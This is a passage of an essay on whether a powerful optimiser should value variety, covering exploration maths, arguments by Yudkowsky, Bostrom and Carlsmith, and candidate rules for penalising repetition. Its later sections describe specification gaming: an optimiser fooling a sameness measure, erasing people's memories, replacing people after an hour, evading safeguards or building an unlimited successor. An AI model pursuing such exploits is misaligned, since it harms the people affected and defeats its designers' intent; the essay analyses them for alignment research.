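| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0% |

An agent that tried something new in every period would get only about half of what was possible. A better plan than any in the table is to stop trying new options after finding one worth more than about 0.999, and then repeat it. Finding one takes about 1,000 tries on average, which leaves even more time for repetition.

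With a longer future, the agent tries more options in total but spends a smaller share of its time trying them. With 100 periods, it would spend 13 of them trying new options. With a trillion, it would try about 1.4 million, or one new option every 700,000 periods. In reality, one try rarely reveals what an option is worth, so a real agent would need to test options repeatedly. That would prolong the search, but once the agent was nearly certain which option was best, it would have little reason to keep searching.

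### When the world keeps changing

The calculation assumes that a good option stays available for ever. Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied what happens when options disappear. They were interested in online advertisements, which stop running when the advertiser's budget is spent or the shopping season ends. If each option has a chance *p* of vanishing in every period, and new ones are again worth anything from 0 to 1, they show that no strategy can average more than:

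(1 − √*p*)/(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 0.990. The agent does best by trying new options until it finds one worth more than that, keeping it until it vanishes, and then starting again. Each search takes about 100 tries and each find lasts about 10,000 periods, so the agent spends 1 per cent of its time on new things and never stops trying them. In general, the share is √*p*, so it would be 10 per cent if options vanished a hundred times as often.

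Over a million periods, an agent in the changing world would try about 10,000 new options, seven times as many as in the fixed one. This gives Tyler limited support. Exploration does not always taper off, but the agent still spends 99 per cent of its time on options it has already tried, and it explores only because options it would rather keep disappear.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics expect competition to keep the world changing, so only minds that go on learning would survive. That seems right as long as there are competitors. But Yudkowsky is worried about an optimiser that has no competitors and can arrange its surroundings as it likes.

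Tyler and Yudkowsky also mean different things by boredom. Tyler means a tendency to give up a search that has stopped producing anything. Yudkowsky means a wish for something new even when the present activity is still the best one available, and only that wish would interrupt the repeated hour. Tyler's own example illustrates the difference, because his machine never gets bored with digging, and a galaxy full of efficient gold mines is what Yudkowsky fears.

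### The cheesecake galaxies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in "Curiosity Isn't Convergent", a section of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't calculate in advance which recipe is best. It has a billion galaxies, and it uses one of them to spend a million years trying every plausible cheesecake once. When further improvements have become tiny, it turns all the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found. It knows that a human would find this boring, but it has no reason to care.

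If the tastiness of cheesecakes were spread evenly, like the options in the calculation above, one galaxy would be more than the mind needed, as long as it could hold two billion cheesecakes. Yudkowsky and Soares use the size of the search to answer the worry that such a mind would stagnate. They argue that by the time it stopped looking, it would have investigated every technology with the slightest chance of being useful.

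A critic might say that nobody can plan for discoveries of this kind, because people often find valuable things while looking into something for no reason. Somebody curious about a discoloured patch of ground might dig up treasure. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* answers that a mind without curiosity could notice how often such digging turns up something valuable and adopt it as a policy. It would always investigate a strange squawking from the bathroom, and would check odd patches of ground when that took little effort.

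*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a position closer to Tyler's. It argues that forcing an AI to ignore every line of thought that didn't directly serve one measure would make it less creative and adaptable, and so worse even at its own task. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since the mind they describe pursues many questions with no direct use. The paper's more serious objection is that there are far too many possible sequences of steps for an agent to work out how each would affect its goal. A real agent would need shortcuts, and something like curiosity might be one of them.

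If so, the agent could come to want the shortcut for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks humans came to love novelty this way, and he and Soares concede that training might also make some useful strategies part of an AI's basic values. They don't expect the result to match the human version. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a shorter answer in the same supplement, they say that even an AI that got bored wouldn't be bored by the same things as a person.

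Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that started with a drive to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That is plausible if the drive was only a means to something else. But an AI that valued novelty for its own sake would lose something it wanted by giving up the drive. They also argue that agents don't willingly change what they care about. Nobody would take a pill that made them obsessed with producing titanium cubes, even if the cubes would make them happy afterwards.

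Tyler is therefore wrong that exploring for practical reasons would give every agent a human sort of boredom. Some artificial agents might still have it, depending on how people built and trained them.

### Whose taste it is

Even if a taste for variety won't appear by itself, people might not want to add it. The economist Robin Hanson, in the first comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, asked whether Yudkowsky was describing the human concept of boredom or only his own. He said plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. When they want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

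A reader replied that these people's lives probably change more than they seem to from a distance, and that they couldn't bear a life as repetitive as one level of a video game. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that some people want no novelty at all, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about learning. If people want a new car mainly to impress the neighbours, they would have no use for the steady supply of new insights that Yudkowsky wants to guarantee them.

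Another reader compared people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still love it with people who must have each new *Final Fantasy*. He thought it would be a waste to give the first group ever more complex games. If the second group's pleasures used far more energy, he asked, wouldn't it be fair to split the energy equally between the groups and let the *Mario Kart* players enjoy theirs for longer?

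So people seem to differ a good deal in how much variety they want, and of what kind. This doesn't make variety worthless, since people also differ in how much they care about music. But it is a problem for Yudkowsky's stronger claim, because if a devoted *Mario Kart* player has a good life, novelty in the sense of learning can't be what gives a life nearly all its value.

### The hedonist's reply

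A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself, would go further than Hanson. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason why people shouldn't turn themselves into pure bliss once they had dealt with any suffering elsewhere.

Suppose the best hour is worth 10, and a thousand different good hours are worth 8 each on average. Repeating the best hour a thousand times gives 10,000, while living the different hours gives 8,000. The hedonist asks what variety provides to make up for the missing 2,000. It can't be relief from boredom, because the people who repeat the hour enjoy it as much the thousandth time as the first.

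A defender of variety could answer that printing a novel's best page three hundred times would not improve the novel, even though every page would then be as good as the best. The hedonist can reply that the repetition would bore readers. The example shows that people want variety in novels, but they may want it for its effect on the reader's mind.

The defender could say that variety is another good besides pleasure, as friendship is. She might treat it as a bonus. If the thousand different hours earned an extra 4,000 for being different, they would be worth 12,000 in total. The repeated hour would then be the worse choice, but it would still have five-sixths of the value of the better one. Or she might say that a repetition adds nothing, in which case a thousand repetitions would be worth 10 in total, against 8,000 for the different hours.

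Only the second way leads to Yudkowsky's conclusion that the future would be almost worthless. If it also applies to bad experiences, it implies that when torturers put a prisoner through the same hour a thousand times and erase his memory after each, the last 999 hours don't matter, which nobody believes. The defender could limit her rule to good experiences, but she would need a reason for treating pleasure and pain so differently. Wei Dai, another participant in these online debates, has compared the human attitude to repeated pleasures with scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond to many victims much as one responds to a few.

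She can take a position between the extremes. Each repetition might be worth a little less than the one before, or variety might matter only up to some point. But the less she discounts repetition, the less disastrous the repeated hour becomes.

### A billion people and one hour

In most versions of the example, the same person lives the hour again and again. A billion people could instead each live it once. One person would need about 114,000 years to live it a billion times.

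Nobody in this world is or could be bored, even with an ordinary human mind, because the hour is new to each person who lives it. If the hour includes a discovery, each person learns something, so it also passes Yudkowsky's test for novelty. Anyone who thinks something is wrong with this world must therefore object to the lack of variety across different people's lives.

Any boredom readers still feel at the description is poor evidence against this world, because trying to picture a billion identical hours means going through the same hour more than once, which none of the inhabitants does.

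Millions of children learn to ride a bicycle every year, and nobody thinks the latest child's delight counts for less because so many others have felt it. Their experiences differ in detail, but even if two children had exactly the same experience, it would be very odd to tell the second that hers was worth nothing.

Variety across people can also leave some people much worse off. If a planner wanted no two people to have the same hour, only one person could have the best hour, worth 10, and others would get hours worth 7 or 6. A woman with a 6 could ask why she had given up 4 for a difference that nobody would ever notice.

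Some people would still prefer the more varied world. Many regret the extinction of a species even if other animals flourish in its place, and the reason they give isn't always that humans would have enjoyed seeing it. This suggests people place some value on variety that no individual experiences. But nobody concludes that the surviving animals' lives are worthless because they are all the same kind.

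### Whether a duplicate adds anything

The billion hours could be worth no more than a single hour. If the people's brains went through exactly the same states, there might be only one experience, which all of them shared. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom called this view Unification and argued against it in favor of Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences that are exactly alike.

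Bostrom first argues that if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. Torturing someone would also be less bad if an exact copy of the victim's brain state happened to exist somewhere else. He finds this very hard to believe.

He strengthens the argument with cosmology. The universe may well be infinite, and if it is, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every possible experience would exist whatever anyone did.

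Another argument is that Unification, the view that identical experiences count only once however many brains have them, would undermine scientific evidence. In an infinite universe, freak errors will lead some scientists to measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 K even if it is really 2.7 K. Other scientists can trust a reading of 2.7 K because far more observers get a correct reading than a freak one. On Unification, the correct readings would no longer be more common. Bostrom adds that, on the same view, a person's brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that had never occurred anywhere else, and stop again at 10:34.

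These arguments make it hard to treat the billion hours as one hour. They also apply to repetition over time, since Bostrom's example includes brains that existed millions of years ago. If he is right, someone who lives the same hour a thousand times, with her memory erased each time, has a thousand experiences.

The argument from an infinite universe is also a problem for anyone who values variety across all lives everywhere. If every possible experience already occurs somewhere, nothing people do could make the universe more varied. Someone who wants more variety would have to value it within something smaller, such as one civilisation or one life.

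But the existence of a second experience doesn't settle how much it is worth. A participant in the discussion of *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* draws this distinction by asking whether people who care less about copies believe in Unification or think, as an ethical matter, that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one. Bostrom's argument about pain bears on both views, because it suggests that a copy of a bad experience matters about as much as the original. It applies less clearly to good experiences, unless copies of them matter in the same way.

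Counting every duplicate in full also has a strange result. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind. Someone splits every wire and component lengthwise with insulation and then moves the halves apart, leaving two computers that do the same thing. Bostrom thinks the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in. If each stream counts in full, a hedonist who ran a happy mind on thick wires could double the good this did by inserting insulation, though the mind would notice nothing. Many people who are sure that a second victim's pain matters might still doubt that inserting the insulation would do much good.

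### How fragile value is

Yudkowsky uses boredom to illustrate the general claim that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless human values shape it in detail. *Value is Fragile* also describes a mind that cares about the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not about whether it has really done so. Another mind cares about everything except conscious experience, and fills the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

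The last of these is a much better example than boredom. If nobody is conscious, there may be nobody for whom anything is good. But in the repeated hour, people really do love each other and understand things, though in the same way each time.

A formal study shows why leaving a value out of a machine's goals can be dangerous. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model human values as a list of attributes that compete for limited resources, and give a machine only some of the list. The machine reduces the attributes it has no instructions about, because this frees resources for the others. If variety reduces pleasure even slightly, a machine that optimises for pleasure will remove as much variety as it can. The paper suggests that the machine could keep the unlisted attributes at their present level, or that people could keep correcting it at regular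 intervals.

In the simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), humans and a machine each rate a finite number of possible outcomes from 0 to 1. The paper proves that if the humans rate no outcome at 1, the machine can agree with them about every outcome except one and still bring about the worst. Its example is a railway junction with two trains. The humans rate the four possible settings of the points at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The machine gives the same ratings, except that it rates the crash at 1, so if it is a powerful optimiser it will crash the trains.

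If the humans are easier to please, the machine has to make more mistakes before the worst outcome is certain. For example, if they rate three outcomes as perfect, it has to be wrong about at least four. The theorem also shows only that a disastrous set of ratings can pass a very strict test, not how likely one is.

The damage depends on how bad the misjudged outcome is. Suppose people would rate the best varied future at 0.9, and a machine without any aversion to boredom chose the repeated hour instead. The loss would be catastrophic if people rated the repeated hour at 0.01, but modest if they rated it at 0.8. The mathematics can't determine which rating is correct, so an argument about what variety is worth is still necessary.

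Cross and colleagues recommend machines that don't optimise as hard as they can. A "quantilizer", for instance, chooses at random from the best few per cent of its options. This could help produce variety even if nobody had specified it. Suppose a machine has to fill a hundred hours, choosing each from ten kinds of hour that are almost equally good. There are 10^100 possible sequences, and only ten of them repeat the same kind of hour throughout. A machine that picked a sequence at random would almost certainly pick a varied one, whereas a strict maximiser would repeat whichever kind of hour was slightly better than the rest.

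In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general reason to think that value is fragile, and the best he finds is an argument known as extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values that agree about ordinary cases may disagree about extreme ones. A powerful optimiser searches among extreme cases, so the future it ranks highest may be no better, by slightly different values, than one picked at random. Carlsmith calls this argument far from airtight, and says that much depends on when and why the two sets disagree. He also cites Katja Grace's remark that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather special kinds of slight difference in values.

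The argument doesn't apply well to boredom. A random arrangement of matter would contain no people, love or pleasure. The mind that lacks only boredom still chooses its experience by every other human standard, so what it repeats is very different from a random arrangement.

Carlsmith mainly worries about what the argument implies for people. He says that a decent number of humans, including several of his friends, endorse values on which it would be fine to repeat the best experience for ever. If leaving out boredom destroys nearly all value, these people are no better than paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view. People who want to maximise pleasure might see each other the same way if each had a slightly different idea of perfect happiness.

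Yudkowsky could reply that people would agree if they thought about it long enough. Carlsmith answers that this is a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. He adds that without this assumption, a person would have to distrust even her own future self, because her values change a little when she reads a book or falls in love.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they could shape the future. One of his friends might fill the galaxies with happy people all having the same marvellous hour. By Yudkowsky's standard, this would be hardly better than paperclips, but it is hard to see why anyone who cared about those people would agree.

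## How an aversion to repetition could be written into a value specification

Anyone who wants a powerful optimiser to respect variety has to give it a rule, whatever their reason for valuing variety. The rule could apply to the optimiser's own activities or to the lives of the people it affects.

### Whose repetition counts

Giving an AI its own aversion to repetition is different from giving it the goal of preventing repetition in people's lives. The two are easy to confuse because an AI that gets bored sounds like one that would understand why people do. But a theatre manager who hates routine might change the lighting every week while the cast perform the same play for forty years, and a computer that has never been bored can plan a varied menu for a hospital. An optimiser with a drive against repetition could satisfy it by inventing new machinery to repeat the same hour of experience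 for ever.

Such a drive might also make the optimiser dangerous. In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, Elpidorou argues that advanced machines will probably experience something like boredom, because an agent that learns for itself needs a way to notice when an activity has stopped being worthwhile. Bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank, so he worries about what a bored machine would do. He suggests that a confined superintelligence would need entertainment.

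The inference from people to machines is weak. Someone who starts a fire out of boredom presumably finds fires exciting, and nothing in the function Elpidorou described would give a machine that taste. Like Tyler's gold-mining machine, it could detect that a search had stalled and begin another. The worry is more convincing if the machine seeks new experiences for their own sake, since that goal would compete with people's interests. Wars are less predictable than peace, so a machine that sought surprises might be slow to end one.

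The rule should therefore count repetitions separately within each person's life. If a single count covered everybody and each repetition was worth 90 per cent as much as the one before, the hundredth child to learn to ride a bicycle would add about 0.003 per cent as much value as the first.

### A value that falls with each repetition

Suppose a woman has 101 experiences available to her, each lasting an hour. The best is worth 10 and the other hundred are worth 8 each. The simplest rule multiplies the value of an experience by a fixed fraction every time she repeats it:

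value = *v* × *d*^*n*

Here *v* is what the experience is worth the first time, *n* is the number of times she has already had it, and *d* is the fraction. If *d* is 0.9, the best experience is worth 10 the first time, then 9, 8.1 and 7.29. An optimiser that always picks the most valuable hour therefore switches to the others after three plays. It takes her through all hundred of them at 8 each, returns to the best one once at 7.29, and then repeats the others at 7.2.

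This stops the optimiser from repeating a single hour, but each experience still loses value every time she repeats it. However long she lives, the best experience can't contribute more than 100 in total, and each of the others can't contribute more than 80, so her whole life can't be worth more than 8,100. If she lived these hours without a break, she would reach 90 per cent of that total after about 93 days. By the end of the first year, an hour would be worth less than 0.001, and the optimiser would have almost no reason to keep her alive for a second year.

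A softer rule could use a logarithm. If *N* hours of an experience are worth *v* × ln(1 + *N*) in total, each extra hour still adds less than the one before, but the total has no ceiling. In the long run the optimiser would divide her time in proportion to each experience's *v*, spending about 1.2 per cent of it on the best experience and just under 1 per cent on each of the others.

Another way is to let an experience's value recover over time. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* points out that interest in repetitive things comes back, as it does for someone who eats strawberries every six months. Suppose an experience regains its full value once she has gone ten hours without it. The optimiser then does best by giving her the best experience twice, followed by ten hours of others, then repeating the cycle. This averages 8.25 an hour and never declines. But it needs only ten of the hundred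 other experiences, so she could repeat the same twelve hours for ever and never encounter the remaining ninety.

### Bonuses for novelty and for learning

The rule could add a bonus, *b*, to anything new instead of marking down repetitions. In the example, a bonus below 2 doesn't change what she does, because a new experience, worth 8, still comes to less than 10 with the bonus added. With a bonus of 3, each of the other experiences is worth 11 the first time, so the optimiser gives her all of them once. After 101 hours nothing is new, so the optimiser returns her to the best experience and keeps her there.

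Engineers often shrink the bonus gradually as the number of visits grows, which delays repetition but doesn't prevent it if the supply of experiences is fixed. A discount makes the favourite less valuable with each repetition, whereas a bonus only makes the alternatives more attractive for a while.

Counting visits works in a board game, where the same position can come up twice. In most settings, moments are rarely exactly alike, so a count would treat nearly everything as new. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes one substitute, the "pseudo-count". It uses a statistical model to estimate how familiar a situation is from how closely it resembles earlier ones.

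Another substitute is surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave agents this reward:

*r* = −log *p*(φ(*x*′) | *x*, *a*)

The agent observes *x*, takes action *a* and then observes *x*′. The function φ summarises the observation by keeping only some of its details, and *p* is the probability the agent had assigned to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, an event the agent had assigned a probability of 1/2 earns 1 bit, and one it had assigned a probability of 1/1,024 earns 10 bits.

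This reward's weakness is that some things stay surprising for ever. A television that switches at random among 1,024 channels yields a reward of 10 bits with every switch, because nobody can learn to predict it. An optimiser that maximised surprise in people's lives could leave them watching such a television.

The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed rewarding learning instead. He holds that something is interesting to an observer while she is getting better at predicting or compressing it, so interest corresponds to the steepness of her learning curve. In its simplest form:

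reward = prediction error before − prediction error after

An earlier paper, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), explains the idea with two extreme cases. An agent that always stays in the dark can predict everything it sees, and an agent in front of a screen of white noise can predict nothing. Neither agent's predictions improve, so neither gets any reward. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010) adds an agent in a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

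This comes close to Yudkowsky's view that something is novel if a person can still learn from it. But added to the values in the example, it works no better than a novelty bonus. Suppose the woman's prediction error for each experience starts at 4 and halves every time she has it, so that the learning is worth 2, then 1, then 0.5. The best experience is then worth 12, then 11, then 10.5, always more than the 10 that the others are worth the first time, so the optimiser always chooses it. With more weight on learning, she would try the others a few times, but she would return to the best experience for good once she had little left to learn.

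### Targets with an upper limit

The rules so far treat more of a good thing as better, or at least never as worse. A *homeostatic* objective has a target instead, like the body's temperature, and penalises both too little and too much:

penalty = *w* × (actual − target)²

Here *w* is the weight on the penalty. Suppose that *w* is 1 and the target is three hours of the best experience a day, with the other hours worth 8 each, as before. The day is worth 198 with three hours of the best experience, 199 with four (after a penalty of 1), and 198 with five. The optimiser therefore chooses four hours, overshooting the target, because the fourth hour adds 2 and the penalty subtracts only 1.

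The remaining twenty hours could all go to one other experience, since the rule sets no target for the others. A better rule might set a target for variety itself, such as twelve different experiences a day. Unlike the other rules, this would also guard against too much variety, such as having to start a new activity every few minutes and so never finishing a book.

### Getting round the rule

Most of these rules depend on a sameness measure to decide when an experience repeats an earlier one, which gives an optimiser a reason to look for weaknesses in the measure. In the fourth hour of the example, a different experience is worth 8 points. If the optimiser changes the colour of the wallpaper and the measure counts the result as new, the best experience is worth 10 again. The change is therefore worthwhile if making it uses up less than 2 points. Over a thousand hours, repeating the best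 experience with a new shade of wallpaper each hour yields 10,000 points, while rotating through all 101 experiences yields about 5,200.

Yudkowsky saw that a slight change in the colour of a game's pixels shouldn't count as novelty, but it can be hard to get a machine to ignore colour. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, a daytime level, and then moved them to other levels. This training helped the agents on another daytime level. It helped less on a night-time level, where agents that summarised the screen with a fixed random network got no benefit. The levels also differed in other ways, but Burda and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the change of colours.

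If the rule counts only the repetitions she remembers, the optimiser could also erase her memory of each hour and give her the same hour again at 10. A reward for learning has the same flaw, as with the mathematician who keeps rediscovering her theorem. Yudkowsky mentions erasing memories when he imagines understanding his own mind so well that everything bores him. He could delete that knowledge and all the memories leading up to it, but he says this would more or less destroy his existence as Eliezer, which a rule that mentioned only repetition would not penalise.

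Counting what has happened to her, whether or not she remembers it, would include the erased hours, but it can't distinguish deliberate erasure from accidental forgetting. If she lost her memory in an accident and then reread her favourite novel, every page would surprise her, and most people would want this to count as a first reading. The erased hours seem wrong because somebody made her forget in order to use the same hour again.

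With a separate count for each person, the optimiser could also replace her with someone who has never had the best experience. The new person gets the full 10 from it, and an hour later somebody else can take their place. If resources limit how many people can be alive at once, the rule gives the optimiser a reason to end every life after an hour.

Designers could forbid each trick as they thought of it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that such safeguards may fail in the same way as the objective they protect, because AI systems can game the safeguards too. For example, an optimiser forbidden to change the wallpaper could still move the furniture.

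### When the measure is too broad

A coarser measure would ignore both the wallpaper and the furniture, but it could also ignore differences that people care about. Suppose the woman has dinner every week with her oldest friend, Ruth, and the measure treats every dinner with Ruth as the same experience. If the first dinner is worth 10 and the discount is 0.9, the twenty-third is worth less than 1 and the fifty-second about 0.05. Within six months, the optimiser would replace dinner with Ruth with a dull evening with a stranger, as long as that evening was worth at least 1. It would also make a potter stop after a few dozen bowls, just as she was becoming good at making them.

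*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) has an example that shows what the measure is missing. A reader buys a novel at a bookshop, finishes it and goes straight back. She wants a different book, because she knows how the first one ends, but she wants the same shop, which she likes more with each visit. A measure that counted repeat visits to shops would require her to keep finding new ones, while a measure that counted repeated books would not.

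*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) shows the same distinction in a simple artificial agent. Ady, Günther and colleagues object that most artificial curiosity rewards an agent for being in an interesting situation, which encourages it to go back there even after it has learned what it wanted to know. Their agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid. Whenever it reached the central square, the program made it curious about another square, chosen at random from a row near the top, and the curiosity stopped when it got there. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the agent came to value the central square highly and kept returning to it, since its curiosity began there, but it placed very little value on the target squares where that curiosity was satisfied.

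The programmers decided in advance which squares raised questions for the agent. A value specification would need somebody to do the same for friendships, crafts and bookshops, or a reliable way for the optimiser to learn it.

Burda and colleagues list three qualities that a good summary of an observation should have, and a measure of sameness needs them too. It should be *compact*, leaving out irrelevant details, *sufficient*, keeping everything important, and *stable*, so that the standard doesn't shift while the agent is learning.

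None of the four kinds of summary they compared was certain to have all three. Raw pixels keep every detail, so the wallpaper trick would still work. Another kind learns to keep whatever the agent can affect. This may filter out a flickering screen, but it may also filter out the weather and the sunset, and a walk in the rain would then count as the same as a walk in the snow. This summary also changes as the agent learns, so two evenings that count as different this year might count as the same next year.

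Sameness could also be a matter of degree. Some researchers who breed programs by artificial evolution measure an event's novelty by its distance from the most similar earlier one. The repeat discount could use a similar measure, with *n* as the sum of an experience's resemblances to everything she has already done. If changing the wallpaper leaves the hour 99 per cent the same, the second, third and fourth plays are worth 9.01, 8.12 and 7.31, so changing it gains almost nothing. If any two dinners with Ruth are only 10 per cent alike, the fifty-second is worth 5.8 instead of 0.05.

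The result now depends almost entirely on these percentages, and nobody has a method for finding the right ones. They would also differ between people, since a regular bowler might notice a dozen differences between two games that look identical to his wife.

### What artificial agents have done

Researchers have been building agents that avoid repetition since about 1990, mainly to help machines learn. The earliest versions of artificial curiosity rewarded prediction errors. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* reports that random events caused problems for this approach almost immediately, and that the first solution was to reward only errors that shrink over time.

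In 2018 Burda and colleagues tested curiosity on a much larger scale. They put agents into 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them only for surprise. The agents never saw the score, but they did better than an agent that moved at random in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how they summarised the screen. They also learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

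Burda and colleagues explain this success by the way games are designed, with levels arranged so that a player who looks for new things also makes progress. The world as a whole has no such designer, and even in a few of the games the curious agent did worse than the random one.

They then tested the effect of random noise. An agent started in the first of nine rooms in a maze and got an external reward only if it reached the last. Agents without curiosity never found the goal in any trial, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

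Later methods reduce the distraction. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) rewards an agent according to how new its surprises are, and reports that its agents changed the channel less often than agents using a standard method. But none of these systems had a powerful optimiser searching for new kinds of noise that the improved measure would still reward.

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, built boredom in directly. Their agent has two models of its surroundings. One predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the agent's chosen action, and the other has to predict it from the situation alone. As the second model catches up with the first, the agent's actions have less and less that is new to reveal. The agent's reward is the amount by which the second model catches up:

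reward = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Once the second model has caught up, the agent can earn no more reward, so it has to try something else. Yu and colleagues compare the two models to a child throwing a ball and a dog catching it. When the dog can predict the throws, the child has to invent new ones to keep the game interesting.

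In the test, the agent explored a simulated landscape where one spot pulled it in and others pushed it away. It explored for 30,000 steps, then spent another 30,000 learning from what it had recorded. Each version ran 128 times.

| Agent | Final prediction error |
|---|---|
| Trained on ideal data chosen by the researchers | 0.84% |
| Rewarded through boredom | 1.24% |
| Rewarded for improving its main model | 1.29% |
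| Rewarded with random numbers | 1.63% |
| Moved at random | 22.1% |

The bored agent did slightly better than the one driven by ordinary curiosity, and too consistently for the difference to be chance. But the agent that got random numbers as rewards made about 98 per cent of the bored agent's improvement over random movement, even though its rewards had nothing to do with what it had learned. Most of the gain therefore can't have come from boredom. The simulation also contained no randomness, so it didn't test whether the bored agent would have kept watching a noisy television.

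Each of these agents has its own drive, and none has to provide variety for anyone else. A language model rewarded for varying its answers would come closer to providing it, but any one person might not see that variety. If a thousand people ask for a story and the model writes a thousand different ones, each person still reads only one, and someone who asks again the next day might get the same kind of story as before.

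Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) also tested homeostatic targets, in *BioBlue*, by giving simple control tasks to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in 10 trials of 100 steps each. In one task the model had to keep a single quantity near a target while it drifted at random, and both models mostly managed this. Another task had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. The models often began well, then drove one quantity far above its target. In one run GPT-4o mini kept both under control for 41 steps before this happened. In the worst run shown in the paper, one quantity finished 10,978 above its target.

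In another task, two goods each gave diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to collect similar amounts of both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort at first, but from the eleventh step it put everything into one good and finished with 1,076 of it and 154 of the other. Explicit advice to balance the goods improved the results but didn't stop the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected these runs to illustrate what can go wrong, and they give no overall failure rates. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer systems may do better. Still, the results show that a system can have a correct description of a bounded goal, follow it for a while and then stop following it.

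Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. A language model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, so it keeps repeating something once it has repeated it a few times. Training may also be responsible if it simply adds different rewards together, since a system can then do well by maximising one and neglecting the rest. They suggest training with rewards that flatten out or have targets, which would make balance the best strategy. A novelty bonus fails in the example for a similar reason. Each further hour of the best experience is still worth a full 10.

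### Limiting the search

A variety term changes which future scores highest, but the optimiser still searches just as hard for that future, and a hard search finds the wallpaper trick and the erased memories. If the measure of variety is slightly wrong, a stronger optimiser will exploit the mistake more.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the optimisation itself must be limited, because nobody can work out in advance how hard a system can pursue an imperfect objective before the results turn bad. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly sets out conditions under which almost any goal defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, because specifying a safe goal would take more information than its designers could realistically provide. Under other conditions, an agent with limited abilities avoids the catastrophe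 and still does valuable work. If this is right, adding variety to a list of values would be one small correction among the huge number the list needs.

One way to limit the search is to have the optimiser accept the first plan that is good enough. In the version of the example where experiences recover their value, it could stop at any plan that averages 8 an hour. A rotation through the hundred ordinary experiences meets that standard, and the optimiser would probably find it long before it had tested a thousand shades of wallpaper. But without a variety term, the repeated hour also passes, with an average of 10. Using both is better than using either alone, because the limit makes strange plans less likely and the variety term makes plain repetition fail.

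A target in the goal doesn't limit the search in this way. An optimiser whose goal is for her to have exactly twelve different experiences a day could still use up a galaxy's resources checking the count. A limit on the search isn't entirely secure either, because the easiest plan that is good enough might be to build a second optimiser without that limit.

Some of the tricks call for a prohibition instead of a score. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends treating matters such as consent and severe safety risks as constraints wherever they apply, and matters such as style as preferences. The system first removes every action that breaks a constraint:

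*A*\* = {*a* : *C*ⱼ(*a*) = 1 for every constraint *j*}

Here *C*ⱼ(*a*) is 1 if action *a* satisfies constraint *j*. The system then picks the action in *A*\* that scores highest on the preferences. A constraint against erasing a person's memories without her consent would rule out the erased hours however many points they were worth. Variety could remain a preference, which people can trade against other things. But the system still maximizes the score among the remaining actions, so it could exploit a badly worded constraint as easily as a badly worded sameness measure.

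The specification also has to set the weight given to variety. In the example, the optimiser leaves the best experience after one play with a discount of 0.5, after three with 0.9, after twenty-three with 0.99, and never with 1. It would be odd for a programmer to fix the discount for everybody before anyone has lived in such a world. The optimiser could instead start with a provisional figure, which the people affected could revise as they found out how they liked the result.

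This has its own difficulties. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves open when continually updating an objective would prevent disaster. An optimiser that scores well when people are satisfied might also change the people, for example by editing out their boredom so that they choose a discount of 1. Someone who loses her memory every hour can't report that she has had enough. We could trust people's answer only if they had tried both kinds of life and remembered them, and if the optimiser had left their memories and capacity for boredom alone until they decided.

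## How to tell a safeguard from an arbitrary bias

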